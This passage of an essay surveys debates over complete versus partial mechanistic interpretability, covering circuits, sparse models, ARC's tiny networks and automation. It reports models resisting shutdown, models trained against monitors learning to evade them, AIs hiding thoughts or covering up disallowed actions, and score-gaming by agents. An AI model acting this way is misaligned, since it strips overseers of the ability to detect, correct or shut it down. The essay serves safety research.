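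Explaining every unit separately might not be enough either. One neuron in an image model responds to foxes' faces and the fronts of cars, which researchers had taken as a sign that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata reinterpreted it as a detector of pointed things, since it also responds to cats' faces but not to a dobermann's. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Nanda worried that such a neuron could still be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one that represents socks. Even 100 units can form 161,700 groups of three. Nobody could check every combination in a large model, so a claim that a model contains no such plan needs to explain how the units work together, as well as what each one represents.

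A mathematician who commented on Gao's essay asked whether many local explanations, each valid for a small region of inputs, could together cover all the relevant inputs. If the regions left no gaps, the explanations would support a claim of absence. The bank's researchers had a good explanation for the region they tested, but the trigger was outside it.

This benefit depends on completeness, meaning that people must either explain each part of the model or show that the part can't do harm. People who accept a low probability of harm can leave some of the model unexplained, but they need a reason to think that the danger isn't concentrated there.

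### Explanations that predict the same behaviour

Gao expects mechanistic understanding to be especially useful when outward behaviour can't show which explanation is right, as when a well-behaved model might be scheming. The comparison of partial methods to print statements and full understanding to a debugger was meant to illustrate this. A yes-or-no experiment can at best halve the number of remaining explanations, so picking one out of 1,000 takes at least ten experiments. These experiments can't identify the true explanation if nobody has thought of it.

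The comparison with debugging supports seeking less than complete understanding, though. A programmer with a debugger stops the program at a suspicious line, reads a few variables, and may never look at the rest. Interpretability researchers can already stop a network anywhere and read every number in it, but they lack variables with meaningful names.

Looking inside a model still requires careful inference. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers often draw stronger conclusions than their evidence allows. They sort evidence into three levels, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and use a model's refusals as an example.

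| Level | What researchers observe | What they may conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Activations at some layer predict refusal | People can read refusal from that layer | Whether the layer has any part in producing refusals |
| Intervention | Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | The change has this effect under the tested conditions | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether the effect holds for new jailbreaks |
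| Counterfactual | For one prompt where a jailbreak worked, a particular change would have produced a refusal | The change would have worked on that prompt | Whether it would work on others |

Several explanations may fit all the evidence at a given level. Joshi and colleagues compare them to two iron filings, one of which is magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, but a magnet can distinguish them. The example suggests that people need the right test more than a full description, since the magnet reveals nothing else about the filings.

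A more basic objection is that internal evidence can also fit more than one account. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that different teams mapped the features of the same AI and got different results. Some of that was probably error, but Bushnaq explains why even perfect tools could be expected to disagree. Suppose a model stores 1,000 animals as combinations of 50 attributes, such as size and furriness. Some of its circuits look up facts about elephants, while others use size, including the size of houses and economies. A researcher who describes the activations in terms of animals will find the elephant circuit simple, but will find a thousand small connections in the size circuit. One who describes them in terms of attributes will find the reverse. Both descriptions reproduce the activations exactly, but each makes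 half of the model look needlessly complicated. Bushnaq proposes identifying the circuits first and then seeing which features they use.

Google DeepMind's team once expected work on internals to be inherently more rigorous than work on outputs, but now reports that it isn't. People choosing between two explanations usually need only one well-chosen fact. Complete understanding would add most where nobody has proposed the right explanation, but some partial tools are also good at suggesting new explanations.

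### Knowing when a fix will fail

Some of OpenAI's Codex models, which specialise in coding, occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt that stopped Gemini 2.5 Pro from resisting. The research group Palisade found this in follow-up work that Google DeepMind mentions. Google DeepMind's team couldn't investigate because the models are closed. It guesses that coding models may seek out anything that resembles a coding puzzle, such as a shutdown script they can disable.

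Gao believes that many pragmatic approaches to alignment are like repairing software by switching vaguely relevant settings on and off until it works again. Someone who does this has no idea what will break the software next. Gao also believes that people who use these approaches know the methods will fail eventually and just hope they last long enough. People who understand why a method works have a better chance of foreseeing its failure.

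The toy network from earlier shows how much they would need to know. Its owners stopped the guarded replies by subtracting 2 from c, and the network computes

guardedness = max(0, c − 1).

After steering, guardedness becomes max(0, c − 3), so the fix works for any message where c is 3 or less. If a new kind of message has a c of 5, guardedness will be 2. Owners who don't know this rule will see the fix work until a message has a c above 3. Knowing the rule would let them predict the failure and subtract more. To do this, they don't need to know the sabotage rule or any other part of the network, as long as nothing else produces guarded replies.

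That condition also requires the owners to show that something is absent, which is hard. But to trust the fix, they only have to rule out other causes of one behaviour, which is much easier than ruling out every kind of hidden goal. Better partial knowledge would therefore provide most of this benefit.

Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* also points out that people used steam engines for a long time without knowing why they worked. The essay is still enthusiastic about solving interpretability, which it says would let developers turn down a model's tendency to cheat or deceive and know precisely why it had behaved strangely instead of guessing. The steam engine example is reassuring only up to a point, because those failures were recoverable. When a boiler burst, other engineers could study the wreckage and build a better one, so they could learn the limits of their designs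 by exceeding them.

### Models that do not exist yet

Gao expects AGI to look very different from current models and therefore wants knowledge that applies beyond them. The Google DeepMind team replies that if AGI comes soon, it expects the first dangerous systems to resemble today's language models. It argues that anyone who expects something wildly different should be less enthusiastic about nearly all experimental safety work, though it grants that more basic research on deep learning might then seem sounder. But the team finds it hard to tell what will transfer, and observes that much interpretability research doesn't. It suggests favouring topics that have stayed relevant for years and across model designs, such as how networks represent more concepts than they have neurons.

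A complete account of one model may not generalize to others. It would include many facts about that model, and its successor might share few of them. General principles apply across models because they leave such facts out. Thermodynamics, for example, grew out of the study of steam engines, but it applies to engines of every kind and doesn't track the molecules in any of them.

Gao thinks complete accounts could lead to general principles, because researchers who rigorously understand small models might notice recurring motifs and use them to understand larger models more efficiently. One commenter wanted to start with one-layer models and move on to two layers, then four, only after fully understanding the smaller ones. Google DeepMind's team is wary of this approach because it thinks toy models and very small language models are so different from the most capable systems that researchers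 may only learn about quirks of those models. It asks such projects to make a stronger case for their relevance.

The team also thinks most discoveries about today's models have no direct use for safety. They matter because they show which methods of investigation work, and people can use those methods on later models. On this view, the lasting benefit is skill in interpreting models, which researchers might acquire from many partial successes. Ambitious research could be a better way to learn that skill because it holds explanations to a higher standard, but researchers can be rigorous without explaining a model completely.

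### Signals that developers optimise against

A developer who can detect bad behaviour will be tempted to train the model until the detector stops responding. In a reply to Gao, a supporter of ambitious research argued that many pragmatic approaches amount to finding a signal and optimising against it, which limits their usefulness because it rewards the model for hiding. Experiments have shown that a model trained against a monitor can learn to evade it while keeping the behaviour its developers wanted to remove. Developers can slow this process by using the signal only to choose between versions of a model, which puts less pressure on the signal than training on it directly. Another commenter thought the reply understated the problem, and imagined an AI that encrypts its thoughts and passes every test until it is too late to respond.

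The supporter gave two reasons to expect more from ambitious work. Developers who understand what is going wrong can fix the cause, so they have less need to optimise against the signal. A signal based on deeper understanding may also be harder to evade, even if they optimise against it just as strongly.

Gaps in a tool's coverage matter more here than in explaining a behaviour or choosing a fix, because training can move a behaviour to whatever the tool doesn't cover, as it could with the toy network's probe. A complete account would have no such gaps, but training changes the model, so researchers would have to keep rewriting the account.

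Developers could optimise against one tool and keep others back for checking, which would let them notice when the tools begin to disagree. This is a partial solution, and it gets weaker as more decisions depend on the held-back tools. A nearly complete account of the model would resist strong optimisation much better than a rough one, but it might still not be enough.

### Whether anyone could hold a complete account

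The commenter who asked Gao what "full understanding" meant also asked what it would enable. Gao's essay discusses debugging at length, but the commenter thought a plan for better debugging would look quite different.

The commenter's objection, described earlier, is that being certain of even one answer requires ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model, which involves more detail than a person can hold, but settling for good approximate answers makes the goal a pragmatic one.

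The commenter used to be more optimistic that approximate answers could be much more robust than those from pragmatic methods. But when researchers disable one component of a network, others compensate, and some components make the network less likely to give the answer that the rest of it supports.

The argument about hidden structure is strongest for claims about every possible input and weaker for questions about what a model has already done. If investigators have a record of the input that led to a particular reply, they can rerun the computation and change parts of it to see what mattered. A hidden rule that had no effect on that reply can't invalidate their explanation of it. The argument also assumes that people have to do the work. AIs could read and check far more detail, but people would then need reasons to trust them.

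There is little disagreement about what to do next. The commenter liked most of the ambitious agendas, wanted them in the field's portfolio, and thought many were more likely than pragmatic work to apply to very different future systems. The commenter mainly objected to urging people to pursue a goal that is probably impossible on the grounds that achieving it would be so good.

In their philosophical work on mechanistic interpretability, Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that neural networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand. But they think the field can succeed only if a "Principle of Explanatory Optimism" holds, and they present this principle as a conjecture. If it is false for some models, a complete account of those models might exist that no human could understand.

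### Internals as one safeguard among several

Nanda argued more broadly in 2025 against expecting interpretability to find deceptive AIs reliably. Many people, at one time including Nanda, had reasoned that a deceptive AI can fake its outputs much more easily than its internal processes, so safety has to depend on examining the internals. Nanda objected that this holds the two kinds of evidence to different standards. Tests of behaviour have deep flaws, but tools for reading internals miss things too, and nobody has known right answers to check them against. Nanda guessed that deception would be in the part of a network that these tools can read, but couldn't be sure. Finding evidence of misalignment seemed much more feasible to Nanda than proving that there is none, so a search that finds nothing is only weak evidence that a model is aligned.

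Nanda concluded that no method now in sight offers highly reliable safeguards for a superintelligence. Nanda allowed for one large exception, that huge numbers of AI researchers might make breakthroughs people can't foresee. Until then, Nanda wanted to combine imperfect safeguards, a view that also appears throughout Wiblin's summary of their interview.

How much combining safeguards helps depends on whether they fail in the same cases. Suppose a probe misses 20 per cent of deceptive models and a reader of written reasoning misses 30 per cent. If their failures are independent, 6 per cent of deceptive models get past both. If every model that gets past the probe also gets past the reader, 20 per cent do, and the reader adds nothing. Tools that use a model's internals could therefore be valuable even when they are no more accurate than tests of behaviour, if they make different mistakes.

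This argument works well against anyone who treats interpretability as the only route to safety, but it doesn't show that people can do without claims of absence. Multiplying the failure rates is useful only if people can estimate them. They can test safeguards on deception they have caught, such as the attempts to cover up disallowed actions that Lindsey mentions, but those cases may be a poor guide to deception that goes unnoticed.

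### The charge that pragmatic work is a trap

In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critique from May 2026, Yogesh argues that pragmatic interpretability tries to satisfy two separate standards. One is whether researchers learned something real about how a model works, and the other is whether they improved a chosen measure, such as how often a monitor catches deception. Pragmatic researchers say they care about both. But they take on the extra work of studying a model's internals, and then compete against simpler methods that don't require it. Yogesh expects the projects that survive to be the ones that improved the measure. Learning something about the model would gradually stop counting as a separate kind of progress.

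Yogesh's example is the natural language autoencoder. Its developers acknowledge that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given description, and that the tool can describe thoughts the activation does not contain. Yogesh argues that the first limitation keeps it from providing understanding and that the second might make it fail as a safety monitor too. This is largely right about understanding but too pessimistic about safety, since auditors with no training data to search were several times more likely to find a planted goal when they used the tool.

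Google DeepMind had partly anticipated the charge. It counts a successful prediction about a model's behaviour as a proxy task, so a project can pass by showing that its explanation is true. That makes performance measures less likely to replace understanding as the goal, though under its guidance the team would still drop work that yields no testable prediction after a few weeks. The team also reports that Lindsey, at Anthropic, finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not very helpful along the way, and is wary of focusing on them too much. Google DeepMind considers Lindsey's team unusually successful at exploratory research, which suggests that Yogesh's worry has some basis.

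The trap is most serious for benefits that nobody can measure on current models. Researchers can show on a benchmark this year that a new misuse probe beats its rivals, but they may have no benchmark for an account that helps rule out hidden goals or that will still apply to a new kind of AI. If they keep only what beats a simple baseline, they could abandon such work for reasons that have little to do with its value. Yogesh's remedy is to commit either to understanding or to the measure. That seems too strict for a whole field, which can fund some projects of each kind.

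### The case for working from the top down

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that the goal of complete understanding was a mistake from the start. AI models are complex systems, with huge numbers of parts and many weak interactions between them. Meteorologists forecast the weather from larger patterns rather than by following every molecule, and few psychologists explain what a person does by adding up the contributions of neurons. Hendrycks thinks AI researchers should also start with larger patterns.

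The ambitious programme doesn't depend on short explanations. Olah imagined one as long as the code of an operating system, which people would consult in parts. Hendrycks has a good objection to short explanations. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, and he doubts that anyone could reduce its behaviour to an explanation of about a paragraph, because then the model would not have needed to be so large. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made a similar point in 2018 about systems that recognise pedestrians. He said that if simple rules could do the job, programmers would have solved the problem long ago.

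Hendrycks also cites the field's record, describing the returns from more than a decade of work as roughly nonexistent. Saliency maps are meant to highlight the parts of an image that drove a model's decision, but in one test they barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the model with random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one clear pattern until researchers tried a different set of sentences. Researchers studying the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla took months to find components involved in a single task, and those components worked less well when the task's format changed slightly.

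*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* lists improvements that came from studying models' internals. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a method of this kind to find a record-setting image classifier. The discovery of induction heads later helped researchers design better alternatives to the standard language-model architecture. These examples contradict the claim that interpretability has produced nothing, but they all came from partial understanding, so they don't support the case for complete understanding.

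Hendrycks recommends representation engineering instead of mechanistic work. This method looks for meaning in patterns across many neurons, then strengthens or suppresses those patterns. Hendrycks and colleagues have used it to make models more honest and harder to attack. Researchers can often remove entire layers without changing a model's behaviour much, which Hendrycks takes as evidence that the overall organisation matters more than any individual part. Olah had given the opposite advice in an essay on the Transformer Circuits Thread, the Anthropic interpretability team's website. Olah wrote that researchers should first study small pieces without a theory in mind, rather than begin, as would be natural, with the questions people care about, because hard experience had shown that neural networks easily mislead people.

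Hendrycks's own remarks about safety create a difficulty for the top-down approach. Hendrycks warns that compressing a model into its main features loses the edge cases, where simple rules fail and risks often arise. This is a serious problem for any summary meant to be complete, and a description that starts from large patterns usually leaves out even more edge cases. A pattern averaged over many transfers would not reveal the bank's hidden rule. If the dangerous behaviour is in the details, the top-down approach can still make models safer on the whole, but it can't support a claim that the danger is absent.

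## How close research has come to complete understanding

Hendrycks's warning about edge cases also applies to explanations that researchers build from small parts. Such an explanation can score well on average in a substitution test like Goh's and still fail on the rare inputs that matter most for safety.

### Testing an explanation

Researchers can replace a model's activations with the values an explanation predicts, or they can propose a circuit and fix everything outside it at its average value. Either way, they look at how much the model's loss rises. Loss is the average penalty for wrong predictions, so lower is better. A common score is

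share recovered = (A − E) / (A − M).

M is the loss of the unchanged model, and E is the loss with the explanation in place. A is the loss when the parts being explained also give only their average values. If M is 3.0, E is 3.1 and A is 4.0, the explanation recovers 0.9 of the 1.0 difference between A and M, or 90 per cent.

Suppose this explanation leaves out a rule that affects one token in 100,000, adding 10 to the loss on each of those tokens. The average loss rises by 0.0001, and the score falls from 90 per cent to 89.99. Someone using the score to improve explanations would have no reason to look for that rule.

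A circuit that does well on this test is enough for the task. To find out whether the model needs the circuit, researchers disable it and leave everything else alone. The test result also depends on which text the averages come from. If every test prompt contains an open quotation mark, averages over those prompts encode that a quotation is open, and the circuit gets credit for something it did not compute. Averages over ordinary text carry much less of this information.

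A stricter test, called causal scrubbing, swaps in activations from other inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent. If the explanation is right that a channel records only whether a quotation mark is single or double, then the channel's value from any other text with the same kind of mark should work just as well. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao writes that the strongest tests researchers can think of give every existing method a score of "precisely zero". Researchers use weaker tests because a test that every method fails can't show which one is better. Gao also writes that few people want to publish a result that passes a harder test but looks no more impressive than an older one.

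Gao takes the zeros as a sign that the field still has plenty of progress to measure. The zeros also mean that the published percentages come from the easier tests, so a score of 90 per cent does not imply that a complete account is 90 per cent finished.

### Circuits in ordinary language models

In 2022 researchers worked out how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Their circuit had more than two dozen attention heads, which move information from one token to another. Gao points out that each head has 64 channels, so the circuit contained over 1,500 channels. The researchers did not try to explain the model's layers of neurons.

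Anthropic's circuit tracing, from 2025, covers much larger models and many more kinds of behaviour. Researchers train a substitute for the model's layers of neurons, made of features that people can label, and draw a graph of how those features led to a reply. They reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Each graph describes only one reply and includes error terms for whatever the substitute failed to reproduce. Gao says the method gives up some rigour to work on the most capable models.

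OpenAI's interpretability researchers also object that when a method first translates activations into features, the circuits it finds may partly reflect the translation. Work on the Transformer Circuits Thread describes one way a graph could mislead even if the features were perfect. A model passes information between layers through a channel with far fewer dimensions than it has features, so the directions for different features overlap. Multiplying through the weights can then show a strong connection between two features that never occur together, such as one for medieval armour and one for tax returns. If researchers could accurately identify these connections, called interference weights, they could delete them and might be left with the model's real circuits.

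*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, found that ordinary neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do, and introduced a method for tracing circuits directly on neurons. This removes one source of error, the translation of neuron activity into features. The result also suggests that part of the difficulty of earlier circuits came from the tools rather than the models.

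### Models trained with few connections

OpenAI's researchers instead trained models that would be easier to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) forced most of a model's weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The models learned to predict Python code, and the researchers tested them on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens.

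For each task, a program searched for the smallest set of parts, or circuit, that could still perform the task when every other part was fixed at its average over the training data. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those the same program found in ordinary models with similar overall loss. Disabling only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

One circuit determines whether a string in the code ends with a single or a double quotation mark. An early neuron activates at either mark, and a second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value selects the matching mark. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, but its four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the model, so this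 explanation leaves out 32 of them.

Another circuit, with 7 nodes and 4 connections, detects whether a list in the code is inside another list. It detects opening brackets, averages the result over all the text so far, and checks whether the average is high enough. The researchers expected this method to fail on long lists. Suppose two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and the model needs at least 0.15 to recognise a nested list. The same two brackets in 100 tokens would give 0.02, so the model would treat the list as flat. When the researchers tried longer lists, the full model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

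This is among the best evidence that ambitious work can produce real understanding, because the explanation predicted a failure that nobody had been looking for. But the explanation covers very little of the model. The researchers chose three of the 20 tasks because they looked simple, and spent about a day explaining each by hand. Gao says that neurons and connections picked at random from the whole model are much harder to interpret than those in these circuits.

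Gao and colleagues also call these models extremely inefficient to train and run, and think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. Training calculates an update for every weight and then sets nearly all the weights back to zero. If one weight in 1,000 is non-zero, a model with 10 million non-zero weights needs 10 billion in total. Larger models gave a better trade-off between ability and interpretability, but the group had trouble going beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights without losing the interpretability.

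One way to avoid the cost is to train a sparse model as a translation of an existing one. At every layer, small networks called bridges convert each model's activations into the other's, and training pushes the pair to keep working when the computation switches between them partway through. The results are preliminary. Gao suggests using bridges to explain a narrow part of an existing model's behaviour, and thinks better measures could lead researchers to a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model.

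### Doubts about the sparse circuits

The program that finds these circuits looks for a small set of parts that does the task well. This doesn't guarantee that the full model does the task in the same way. If a model uses two methods, the search may keep only the shorter one, and the circuit will still look complete. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, replicated OpenAI's main results but presented evidence that the circuits don't match the model's true computations.

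*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) studies models of about 416 million weights, trained to predict steps in computer-checked proofs. The researchers trained three models separately at each of five levels of sparsity, from none to 90 per cent. Repeating the training matters because a difference between one sparse model and one ordinary model could be due to chance. As the title indicates, conclusions about circuits depend on how researchers extract and compare them.

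Setting weights to zero after training doesn't seem to bring the same benefit, at least in image models. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) compared pruned image classifiers with ordinary ones. Circuits in the pruned models contained far fewer weights, but only because the pruning had removed weights everywhere. The circuits had just as many nodes, and different classes shared nodes just as much. Several other measures of simplicity changed about as much when Zhang gave an ordinary model the extra training without the pruning. So a smaller circuit is weak evidence of a simpler computation unless researchers say what they are counting and compare it with a suitable baseline.

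A more encouraging follow-up addresses the gap between understanding circuits and understanding whole models. A component may do one thing in the few prompts a researcher studies and something else in other text. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* therefore examined individual weights across all the training data, used a language model to write the explanations, and concluded that the weights are interpretable. If that holds up, researchers could start from the weights and discover circuits they had not thought to look for, which they would need to do to claim that a mechanism is absent from a model. The result would still apply only to models trained to be sparse.

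### Reading models that already exist

Cammarata's work on ordinary models at Goodfire drew more attention in 2026 than any of these studies. In 2023, at OpenAI, Cammarata had interpreted 1.7 per cent of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times reports that he now finds a single main meaning for about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500. The sampling error is about 4 points either way, so the sample is large enough to show a big change. But the two figures come from different methods and standards, and Zvi Mowshowitz warns against treating the difference as a like-for-like improvement.

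In the newer model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that 90 per cent of neurons had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent were not yet understood. He thinks researchers saw unrelated jobs packed randomly into a neuron when one job had actually grown out of another. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would conclude that the neuron mixes unrelated things.

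Cammarata also argues that explaining a whole network may be easier than explaining only the parts people care about most, because each neuron researchers identify limits what its neighbours could be doing, as in a crossword. If he is right, this undermines one argument for partial tools, that people can save effort by studying only deception or only evaluation awareness. He also suggests that studying a network's own mechanisms might be most of what interpretability needs, but labels this idea highly speculative.

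According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, Nanda thought Cammarata's definition of a single meaning was too loose and that the essay did not change the big picture. The definition, "has one main job, often with small related offshoots", is a loose standard for someone trying to rule out hidden rules, since a rule could be in an offshoot or in a neuron's weaker activity.

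Other work decomposes the weights themselves, writing a layer's large table of weights as a sum of simpler tables. One table might handle quotation marks and another brackets, and most inputs would need only a few. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) uses this kind of approach to find circuits in existing models, without training a sparse one. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, doesn't expect any single method to win. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, he predicts that researchers will use weight decomposition for attention, and he considers the layers of neurons fairly tractable already. For the activations that pass between layers, he favours methods that let a concept occupy several dimensions. In an image model, for instance, a rabbit's ears and face can have different positions within one small region of the activations.

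### Networks with fewer than 1,500 weights

Each of these projects explains part of a model with millions or billions of weights. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of alignment, thinks the field has neglected explaining very small models in full. In January 2026 it released a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights. The largest one its researchers thought they more or less fully understood had 32 weights.

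ARC's *AlgZoo* uses a demanding definition of understanding. An explanation must let someone calculate how accurate the network is by reasoning from its weights, without running it on examples. The smallest of three networks ARC describes takes two numbers, x and then y, and must say which is the second largest, meaning the smaller one. ARC built a version by hand that shows what a complete explanation looks like. After reading both numbers, its two neurons hold

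max(0, y − x) and max(0, x − y).

It gives the first position a score of y − x and the second a score of x − y, and picks the higher. If x is 3 and y is 1, the scores are −2 and 2, so it correctly picks the second position. Anyone can check that this works whenever the numbers differ.

ARC divided the trained network's possible inputs into six regions, in each of which the output follows a simple formula, and showed that the answer is always right in four of them. In the other two, a pair of weights that should cancel differ by about one part in 2,048. ARC used that difference to calculate an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, close to the measured rate. Finding that rate by testing alone would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

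| Weights | Numbers in the list | Accuracy of trained network | Accuracy of ARC's handmade version | Did ARC understand the trained network? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | Nearly 100% | 100% | Yes |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | 99.99% | More or less |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | 99%, with more neurons | No |

Checking every region doesn't work for deeper networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially. ARC also requires an explanation to be concise. It counts, in bits, the surprising facts an explanation relies on and compares the total with the amount of selection that training applied to the network. The explanation of the smallest network relies on about 40 bits, which ARC thinks is about right. A list of billions of regions would contain far more information than the weights do, so it would restate the network's behaviour without explaining it.

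In the 432-weight network, the researchers found neurons that compute the largest number so far and others that compute the largest number excluding one particular input. This is a sensible method, since leaving out the largest number reveals the second largest. But they could explain only 5 of the 16 neurons this way. The other 11 had denser connections, and the small approximations in the explanation added up. In *Okay, you successfully nerd-sniped me into interpreting the model :)*, a discussion under ARC's announcement, a reader found that the network's state follows a spiral over time and that the angle records an input's position. An ARC researcher asked whether this could lead to an estimate of accuracy based on the weights alone, and the reader was still working on that.

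ARC considers understanding such networks practically a prerequisite for understanding language models, which can easily do the same tasks. Size may not be the right measure of how hard a model is to understand, so one with billions of weights is not necessarily hopeless.

Training packs everything these tiny networks do into a handful of neurons, and one reader found that disabling almost any one of them badly hurt accuracy. Cammarata reports that larger models learn narrower neurons that are easier to recognise. Still, the small networks show that even a good partial account of a network can fall far short of predicting its performance.

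### Predicting rare outputs from the weights

ARC cares about calculating from the weights because it could reveal behaviour too rare to turn up in tests. When ARC announced a contest for such methods in 2026, it said it eventually wants to answer questions such as whether an AI would undermine human control in some unusual situation. Running the AI on many inputs may not answer this, because a highly intelligent system might not fall for tests designed to trap it.

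ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports a first success, on untrained networks with random weights. The method starts with a description of how the inputs vary and works out, layer by layer, how the activations must vary, without running any inputs through the network. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each, it sometimes matched the accuracy of ordinary testing with less than a hundredth of the computation.

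The results for rare outputs are more relevant to hidden rules. If an output occurs once in a million runs, a developer who does 10,000 test runs has about a 99 per cent chance of never seeing it. With a similar amount of computation, ARC's method can sometimes estimate the probability of an output this rare to within 30 per cent.

The method does not yet work on trained networks. It assumes that activations roughly follow a bell curve and tracks only the simplest departures from it, but training can make much more specific departures important. The bank's rule, which applied only when three unrelated conditions held together, would be one of these. ARC hopes to give the method hints about which departures to track and to update those hints throughout training, but expects this to be much harder than what it has done so far.

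### Obstacles in large models

Google DeepMind lists several obstacles that make it hard even to collect reliable evidence about a large model. For example, a model can spread a feature across layers. Suppose three successive layers each contribute a third of the signal for "this is a test". A researcher who studies only one layer sees a weak pattern among many others and may dismiss it as noise. Tools that read several layers together can help, but they have to reconstruct more, so they can go wrong in more ways.

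Reconstruction error is a second obstacle, and the team sees no sign that it will go away. Small errors can compound over a long computation. If each step of an explanation kept 95 per cent of the relevant information and the losses multiplied, ten steps would keep about 60 per cent. Real errors may partly cancel, or may fall on information the model doesn't use, but researchers would need to check.

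The third obstacle, self-repair, can distort the experiments themselves. Suppose one attention head adds 3 to the score of the right answer, and a second head adds 2 only when the first is missing. A researcher who disables the first head will see the score fall by only 1 and will underestimate the head's importance by two-thirds. Disabling both heads would show the full drop of 3, but GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, which make 10,296 pairs, and a backup may involve more than two heads. The circuit traced in 2022 has backups of this sort, which became active when researchers disabled the heads that normally supplied the name.

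Complete understanding is also harder to reach for long agentic runs, in which a model uses tools and acts on the results over many steps. If an explanation predicted each token correctly 99.9 per cent of the time, independently, it would predict a whole run of 1,000 tokens 37 per cent of the time and a run of 10,000 almost never. Most mispredicted tokens would not affect the outcome, but one that determined which file the model deleted would. Anyone who wants to say in advance what a model will never do has to account for every possible run.

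If most neurons do have one main function, as the late-2026 results suggest, features overlap less than Google DeepMind feared. But other components could still compensate, and a long run would be no more predictable.

### Whether AI could do the work

The simplest argument for automation is the amount of labour the research needs. OpenAI's researchers needed about a day to explain each small circuit. If a large model contained a million circuits of that difficulty, one person working 250 days a year would need 4,000 years to explain them, but 10,000 AI agents working at the same speed would need 100 days. The work also divides into many small pieces, and researchers can score many of them automatically. One of Gao's supporters cites this as a reason to think ambitious research could finish in time, and adds that people could prepare for it now.

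AI already does some interpretability work. Cammarata read neurons with the help of AI tools, and a language model wrote the explanations of individual weights in sparse models. Researchers have made some investigations systematic enough for agents to carry out, which Google DeepMind counts as real progress. The survey by Barez and colleagues treats automated interpretability as a separate research direction, with its own governance concerns and proposed guardrails.

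These are mostly tasks in which a person has already decided what a good answer looks like. There is less evidence about research in which the AI must find a new approach. ARC's contest is a fairly direct test of this, since entrants can measure whether an idea works, and some of them used leading AI models. One entrant recalled that one of these models had produced no significant improvement on its own. One person's recollection about one model is weak evidence of what a large, well-organised team of agents could do.

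More labour may not be enough to explain the 432-weight network. Several researchers had studied it closely, and ARC said that even an estimate as efficient as ordinary testing would be a major breakthrough. An AI that could read neurons a thousand times faster would help only if reading neurons can yield the missing explanation. That difficulty also makes the network a good test of AIs that do research. It is tiny, ARC has published it, and anyone can check a proposed method by adding noise to the weights and comparing the method's estimates with the altered networks' actual accuracy.

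No such check exists for large models. An AI that tries to raise a score will exploit whatever the score leaves out. The outside study of natural language autoencoders showed this when a tool rebuilt activations well from descriptions that were almost entirely false. Thousands of agents could produce a very long explanation that recovers 99 per cent of a model's performance but omits a rule that applies once in a million inputs. People could have other AIs look for omissions, but they would need tests strict enough to show when the search had failed, and every current method scores zero on those tests.

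ARC plans to automate the calculation without necessarily producing anything a person could read. It describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, "but perhaps not as 'interpretability'". If the plan succeeded, developers might learn that a model has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing some disastrous output and train the model to lower that chance, without knowing why the model would produce that output.

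## Whether recoverable mistakes justify favouring partial tools

Nobody can yet fully explain a large model, so developers who want to look inside one have to rely on partial tools. The online forum question *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* asks what overall plan those tools serve. The person asking could see how ambitious work might transform the situation, for instance by guaranteeing that an AI honestly reports its beliefs, but partial tools seemed to them only to make existing safety plans work somewhat better.

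One possible answer is that people plan to learn from mistakes. Developers release a model, notice when something goes wrong, use partial tools to find out why, and correct it. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have not defended their choices in quite these terms, but a reconstruction of the argument would have five premises:

1. Serious flaws show themselves before they do irreversible harm.
2. The tools developers already have can find the cause.
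3. The fix removes the cause and not only the symptom.
4. The lesson carries over to the next model.
5. Developers have the time and the will to act.

If all five premises are true, partial tools are enough without complete understanding. But a flaw can do lasting damage if any premise fails for it. If each premise held for 90 per cent of flaws, independently of the others, all five would hold for only 59 per cent.

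### Flaws that stay hidden

In most technical fields, people try a design, see what goes wrong and change it. John Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) argues that humanity will probably survive if this also works for alignment, and that safety researchers should therefore concentrate on the cases where it doesn't.

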